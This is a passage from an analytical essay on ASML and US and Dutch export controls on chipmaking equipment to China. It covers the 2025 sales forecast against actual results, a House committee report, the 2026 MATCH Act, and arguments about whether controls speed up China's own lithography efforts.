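Both reports warn that countries hit by export controls may retaliate, which could leave ASML facing conflicting laws and legal liability. This risk had become more concrete by the second report, after China restricted exports of certain rare earths in 2025 and extended the rules to products made abroad that contain them. This resembles the American approach of controlling foreign goods based on what they contain. ASML had been preparing since early 2024, mainly by examining the magnets in its machines, and reported no material effect on customers.

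China then suspended these restrictions until 10 November 2026 under a trade agreement with the US. In the same agreement, the US suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. ASML said the rule would have affected a limited number of its business partners. Both suspensions changed ASML's exposure, although the Dutch government was not a party to the agreement.

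### The forecast for 2025 and the result

In October 2024 ASML cut its forecast for 2025 total net sales to between €30 billion and €35 billion, the lower part of its earlier range. It expected about 20% of those sales to come from China. Its shares fell 16% on the day of the announcement. The table compares this forecast with the results. The amounts for China and other countries are calculated from the totals and China's share.

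| | 2024 result | Forecast for 2025 | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total net sales | €28.3 billion | €30–35 billion | €32.7 billion |
| China's share | 36.1% | about 20% | 29.1% |
| Sales to China | €10.2 billion | €6–7 billion | €9.5 billion |
| Sales elsewhere | €18.1 billion | €24–28 billion | €23.2 billion |

ASML's total sales were in the middle of its guidance range, but sales to China were at least €2.5 billion higher than forecast, and sales to all other countries combined were lower. If sales elsewhere had been the same and China had accounted for exactly 20% of the total, ASML would have sold about €29 billion, which is below its guidance.

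The forecast followed from ASML's account of its backlog, in which sales would return to what its 2024 report calls "more normalized" levels once it had delivered the old Chinese orders. ASML revised its view of China in mid-2025 and acknowledged in that year's annual report that the Chinese market was stronger than it had first expected, for both lithography and chipmaking equipment in general.

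Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, wrote in *Financial performance* that the DUV business in China had been stronger than anticipated. This offset DUV sales elsewhere, which were "marginally lower" than anticipated because demand for mature chips remained weak. The shortfall outside China looks more than marginal when compared with the October 2024 guidance, although Dassen may have had a later forecast in mind.

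He identified the machines but did not explain why Chinese companies kept buying them. Old orders can't be the whole explanation, because ASML knew its own backlog when it made the forecast. New orders must have been larger or arrived faster than it expected. As in 2023, some buyers were probably trying to buy before the next restriction. ASML had made a similar mistake in January 2023, when Wennink predicted flat Chinese sales for a year in which they tripled. Two cases are not many, but in both the company underestimated how much China would buy while governments were tightening the rules.

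Press reports made the expected drop look steeper than it was. Teng, for example, wrote that China had contributed nearly half of total revenue in the first three quarters of 2024. That figure very likely came from ASML's quarterly breakdown by region, which covers system sales but not service and upgrades. Service and upgrades made up 23% of revenue in 2024 and go largely to owners of EUV machines, none of whom are in China. The first three quarters were also unusually strong for China. Its share of system sales for the full year was at most 47%, which assumes that all of ASML's Chinese revenue came from machines. As a share of total revenue, sales to China were forecast to fall from 36% to 20%, which was still a large drop.

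### The House committee's report

Strong sales to China also drew attention in Washington. On 7 October 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which studies competition with the party, published the results of a long investigation and announced them in *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat led the investigation together. The committee had obtained sales data from ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research.

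According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, which was 39% of the companies' revenue and 66% more than in 2022. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of that spending. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, and most of its dry DUV machines, which are simpler, in both 2023 and 2024. At four of the five companies, 45% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from firms that the US now restricts. That figure includes sales made before the US restricted the buyer.

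The committee objected to what the law allows. It did not accuse ASML or anyone else of breaking the law, and said it had not looked into compliance. It recommended that the US and its allies extend their bans on older immersion machines from certain plants to all of China. If the Netherlands and Japan refused, the committee wanted Washington to apply US rules to Dutch and Japanese machines, on the ground that they contain chips made with American technology.

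Several of the committee's findings count against ASML's arguments. Fouquet had defended Chinese production of mature chips as necessary for the world, but the committee pointed out that weapons and surveillance systems also use less advanced chips. It also rejected the idea behind Wennink's warnings, that stricter controls would make Chinese toolmakers try harder. Beijing's 2015 plan already aimed for Chinese-made immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, and China had yet to produce a commercially viable version of either. The committee argued that Chinese toolmakers might already be receiving as much money as they could use, so stricter controls would not increase their efforts. This is a good point about funding, but it overlooks the customers that controls can bring to Chinese toolmakers.

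The committee gave Fouquet some support on another point. It objected that American controls had created an "unlevel playing field", on which foreign toolmakers could sell to restricted Chinese firms while their American rivals could not. Wennink had made the opposite complaint in 2022, that the EUV ban favoured the Americans. Concern about the sales of Applied Materials and Lam is an economic motive, and the committee's document includes it alongside the military one. Fouquet was therefore right that economic interests play a part in the American campaign. This does not show that the security concern is a pretext, since a government that believes a sale is dangerous will also object when a foreign competitor makes it.

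ASML and the other four companies cooperated with the investigation. The committee showed each of them summaries of the relevant findings, offered to discuss them, and incorporated some of their comments. ASML's general answer to such criticism, given in its 2025 annual report, is that it aims to supply customers with systems that the export controls do not cover. This addresses the legality of its sales, which the committee had not raised. ASML had also reassured investors in December 2024 that its long-term scenarios don't depend on where its machines go, which gave the committee grounds to doubt that losing Chinese customers would do the company lasting harm.

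Later in October 2025, ASML warned that its sales to China would fall steeply in 2026. A similar forecast a year earlier had been wrong by billions. This time, China's share of sales was likely to shrink even if the forecast was wrong again, because ASML expected sales of EUV machines, which no Chinese customer can buy, to grow rapidly.

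## ASML's case against the MATCH Act, 2026

In April 2026 a bipartisan group in the US Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill much like the one the House Select Committee had recommended six months earlier. It would end most sales of immersion machines to China and restrict the servicing of machines already there. ASML has opposed it with a narrower version of Wennink's old warning, arguing that China will develop its own machines faster if the controls go too far. Fouquet has also suggested holding back the newest technology and continuing to sell older machines as an alternative.

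### What the bill would do

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate version on 13 April with one Republican and two Democratic colleagues. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), allied governments whose companies make key chip equipment would have 150 days to match American controls. They would have to stop sales of all DUV immersion machines to China, except to existing foreign-owned plants. They would also have to stop nearly all equipment sales to listed Chinese plants and refuse licences for servicing there.

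The list covers every Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips. It also covers all plants of SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever they produce. Chinese toolmakers and the partners of all these firms are on the list too. Servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and troubleshooting.

The bill covers immersion machines at a minimum. Its general test covers any chip equipment that China cannot make at comparable quality and in volumes that meet 75% of its demand. American officials could decide that ASML's simpler dry DUV machines meet this test too.

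The Netherlands already requires a licence to export ASML's immersion machines, but that would satisfy the bill only if Dutch policy was to refuse the licences. The Dutch government could therefore no longer do what it did in 2024, when it regained authority over two models by adding them to its own control list. If an ally did not comply, the US Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to the ally's machines, restrict the use of essential components in them, or both. Any American content in a machine would be enough for US jurisdiction, as would a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, and it is hard to imagine an ASML machine without such a chip.

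The House version became milder in committee. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, proposed a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
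| Licences for immersion machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The difference on servicing may be smaller than it looks. A reporting clause in the House text says officials should review servicing applications "under the same standard", which might mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales.

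The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters then sought to attach it to the defence authorisation act, which often carries other legislation because Congress passes it every year. The full House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By late November the MATCH Act was part of the Senate's defence bill, according to *Lithography War* (2026), a commentary on the controls by @lithos_graphein.

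The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report of 5 December, said Congress was trying to include it in the final defence act before the year-end recess. The report still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days. Negotiators could still change the text.

### Fouquet's threshold and the "generation gap"

On 14 October, after ASML published its third-quarter results, Roger Dassen told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026) cites Reuters for the remark in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

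Fouquet had explained the reasoning to the Financial Times in September. He accepted that governments may restrict some technologies for obvious and legitimate reasons, but said that excessive limits would backfire because they leave a country without hope. He said that despair makes people develop their own technology faster and that they may at some point become strong competitors, according to *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社).

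This claim is more moderate than Wennink's because it allows for controls that do no harm. It also depends on where the threshold lies, and Fouquet has not said how to find it. China has had no legal access to EUV machines since 2019. If losing hope drives a country to build its own machines, the EUV ban should already have driven China to build EUV machines. The argument works better for immersion machines, because Chinese chipmakers can still buy ASML's older models and the bill would end that.

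Fouquet described his alternative in a May 2026 interview in Beverly Hills, before a conference of the Milken Institute, an American think tank. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, had argued there the night before that companies should sell worldwide but keep their best and latest products closer to home. Fouquet called him "totally right", according to AIChief, a website that republished the interview. He said a company can keep its technological advantage "by maintaining a generation gap in what you sell". Nvidia sells chips that are a few generations old, which lets it do business without helping to create a strong competitor.

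He has since lobbied against the bill in Washington, and he made the same proposal to Semafor, an American news site, on 25 November.

A generation gap would change little for ASML in the short term, since China already gets no EUV machines and ASML has planned since 2024 on getting no licences for its newer immersion models. Proposing one is therefore mostly a defence of the current rules. Over time, though, the rules would have to loosen, because a moving gap lets companies sell better products every few years. Applied strictly, it would eventually let China buy the NXT:2000i and perhaps early EUV machines. Fouquet may not intend that, but if the limit stayed fixed, the gap would soon grow to more than a generation as new machines came out.

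The comparison with Nvidia is also imperfect because an old AI chip still performs like an old chip, while an old lithography machine can make more advanced chips than its designers intended. SMIC showed this with its 7-nanometre process, and a machine can be used this way for decades. A gap between machines therefore does not guarantee an equal gap between the chips they make.

### The case for the bill

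The bill's sponsors want to deny China "chokepoint" equipment that it cannot build itself (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). On this reasoning, the West should use China's dependence on ASML while it lasts, and ASML's warning that China will catch up is a reason to act sooner. @lithos_graphein, who is sceptical of the bill, describes this as Washington's working assumption, along with a belief that very powerful AI is close and that the West must have it first.

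Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, rejects ASML's central premise, arguing that Beijing will replace ASML whatever the company is allowed to sell. If he is right, continued sales help China's chipmakers without making China any less determined. Supporters of the bill mainly cite Huawei's AI chips, which Chinese plants make with DUV machines.

They also see a gap in the existing rules, which depend on what each plant produces. A Chinese company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers want to prevent this by covering all the plants of the five named companies. Such transfers are also a problem for the generation gap, which would leave many older machines in China that chipmakers could move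 between plants.

Fouquet replies that making the Huawei chips without EUV takes many extra steps and lowers the yield. This is true, but a plant can make up for a poor yield by processing more wafers, which requires more machines. A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as much machine time as a layer that needs one. So the inefficiency Fouquet describes increases China's demand for immersion machines, and ASML's sales help to meet it. His reply would be stronger if ASML sold China few of these machines, but in 2024 most of its immersion machines went there.

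The bill also reflects commercial interests. Both versions call for a "level global playing field", and the House text forbids extending the deadline if that would harm American companies' technological leadership relative to allied companies. These clauses partly support Fouquet's 2024 remark about economic motives, although American toolmakers would also lose Chinese sales under the bill.

### Chinese lithography since 2023

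The most important evidence since the first DUV controls is a December 2025 Reuters report that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Reuters described the project as the result of a six-year government drive, which would have begun at about the time ASML's EUV licence lapsed.

The timing fits ASML's argument that controls push China to build its own machines. But Beijing's ambition to build EUV machines dates from its 2015 plan, so the controls can at most have added money and urgency. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much without knowing what Beijing would have spent if SMIC had received its EUV machine in 2019.

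Fouquet dismissed Chinese progress in the May interview, saying, "The facts point to very little, if any, progress at all." *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet on his company's monopoly* (2026), a repost of the interview, ran under a headline saying that no one was coming for the company. His view fits poorly with Dassen's warning five months later. If China had made so little progress after seven years without EUV machines and more than two without the newest immersion machines, ASML needs to explain why the next restriction would be different. The best reason is that the bill would cut off the older immersion machines, which most Chinese chipmakers still use and which a Chinese company might copy sooner than EUV.

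The Chinese press is more optimistic. In May an expert told the state newspaper Global Times that China had continued to advance in immersion lithography and that ASML must take this seriously as a "commercial reality". This is weak evidence, because the statement is general and state media have an interest in making the controls look futile. In June 2026 Liu wrote in the South China Morning Post (*How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*) that there was a limit to how far chipmakers could go with older equipment and new approaches.

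Chinese chipmakers were still ordering heavily from ASML in 2026, which they would have less reason to do if a good Chinese machine were available. Those orders may be better evidence than anyone's statements about the chipmakers. The evidence as a whole suggests that the controls probably strengthened an existing Chinese effort to replace ASML's machines, and that this effort had not yet succeeded. This supports Moolenaar on the effort's origin but doesn't settle Dassen's claim about its speed.

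The bill's restrictions on servicing could bring the biggest security gain, but they are also where ASML's warning is most plausible. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has about 350 advanced lithography machines in operation. If ASML had to stop supplying parts and service for them, existing plants could produce less, but they would also have an urgent reason to work with Chinese suppliers, starting with spare parts and repairs.

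### The money at stake

ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its total sales in 2026, according to the October results that Zhang reported. If total sales stayed at the 2025 level of €32.7 billion, sales to China would be about €6.5 billion, down from €9.5 billion in 2025. They would match the 2025 figure only if total sales reached about €47.5 billion, so they have probably fallen over the year as a whole. ASML also forecast about 20% for 2025, which was far too low, but it made this forecast in October, leaving much less time for it to go wrong.

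ASML's sales in China nevertheless rose by 109% from the second quarter to the third, according to Rochefort (2026) in *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %*. Fouquet attributed the demand to Chinese investment in chip production, and he expected the construction of new plants to support it in 2027 and beyond. Some customers may also have been buying ahead of the bill, both versions of which mention the risk that China will use any delay to stockpile machines. One quarter is too short to tell these causes apart, particularly because a few deliveries of expensive machines can change the figure.

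The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which drew on the Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. This is roughly ASML's entire business in China, so it is best read as an upper limit, since the bill would still allow sales to existing foreign-owned plants there, such as those of Samsung and TSMC.

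葉 reported that JPMorgan expected a smaller loss, 10% of ASML's estimated 2028 revenue. That is half of China's present share. JPMorgan may have assumed that the share would shrink anyway, or that some sales would continue under the bill or move to other countries. The last possibility fits ASML's long-term scenarios, which are based on worldwide demand.

### The June allegation about an EUV machine

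ASML's proposal assumes that the newest machines can be kept out of China. In June 2026, the Trump administration confronted ASML with concerns that one of its EUV machines might have reached the country in breach of the export restrictions, according to Chen (2026), in *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*. Chen cited Bloomberg, whose sources were people familiar with the matter. ASML denied it, according to 24matins' *La guerre des semi-conducteurs passe par ASML* (2026).

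Accounts differed on whether the suspicion concerned a complete machine or only components. Components are easier to smuggle, and engineers can learn from them. A complete EUV machine is far harder to hide and would be hard to keep running without ASML's parts and staff. No American official has published evidence for the rumour, and the South China Morning Post wrote that people had ridiculed it.

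The allegation is weak support for the bill because, even if true, it would show a failure to enforce the ban on EUV machines, and a ban on DUV machines would not correct that failure.

### The Dutch government's objection

The Dutch government also opposes the MATCH Act, mainly because it believes each country should set its own export controls and regards the bill as an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. Members of the Dutch parliament supported this position in November, and some called for European measures to protect companies such as ASML, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, likewise said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

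ASML can use the Dutch government's argument that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls, as Fouquet did in 2024 and 2025 when he asked what was right for Europe. But that argument would not apply to a ban the Dutch government chose freely, whereas ASML's warning about Chinese competition would, because it concerns the controls' effects. The government could refuse to let the United States decide and still conclude, on its own assessment, that China should get fewer immersion machines. It has tightened its own rules several times since 2023, so ASML cannot count on Dutch sovereignty to protect its sales.

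The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said in September that he had repeatedly discussed with President Trump how to protect Dutch exports of chip equipment from American restrictions. The White House may not be able to guarantee that protection. A senior European official said that when the EU raised the MATCH Act, the White House replied only that the bill was an initiative of Congress.
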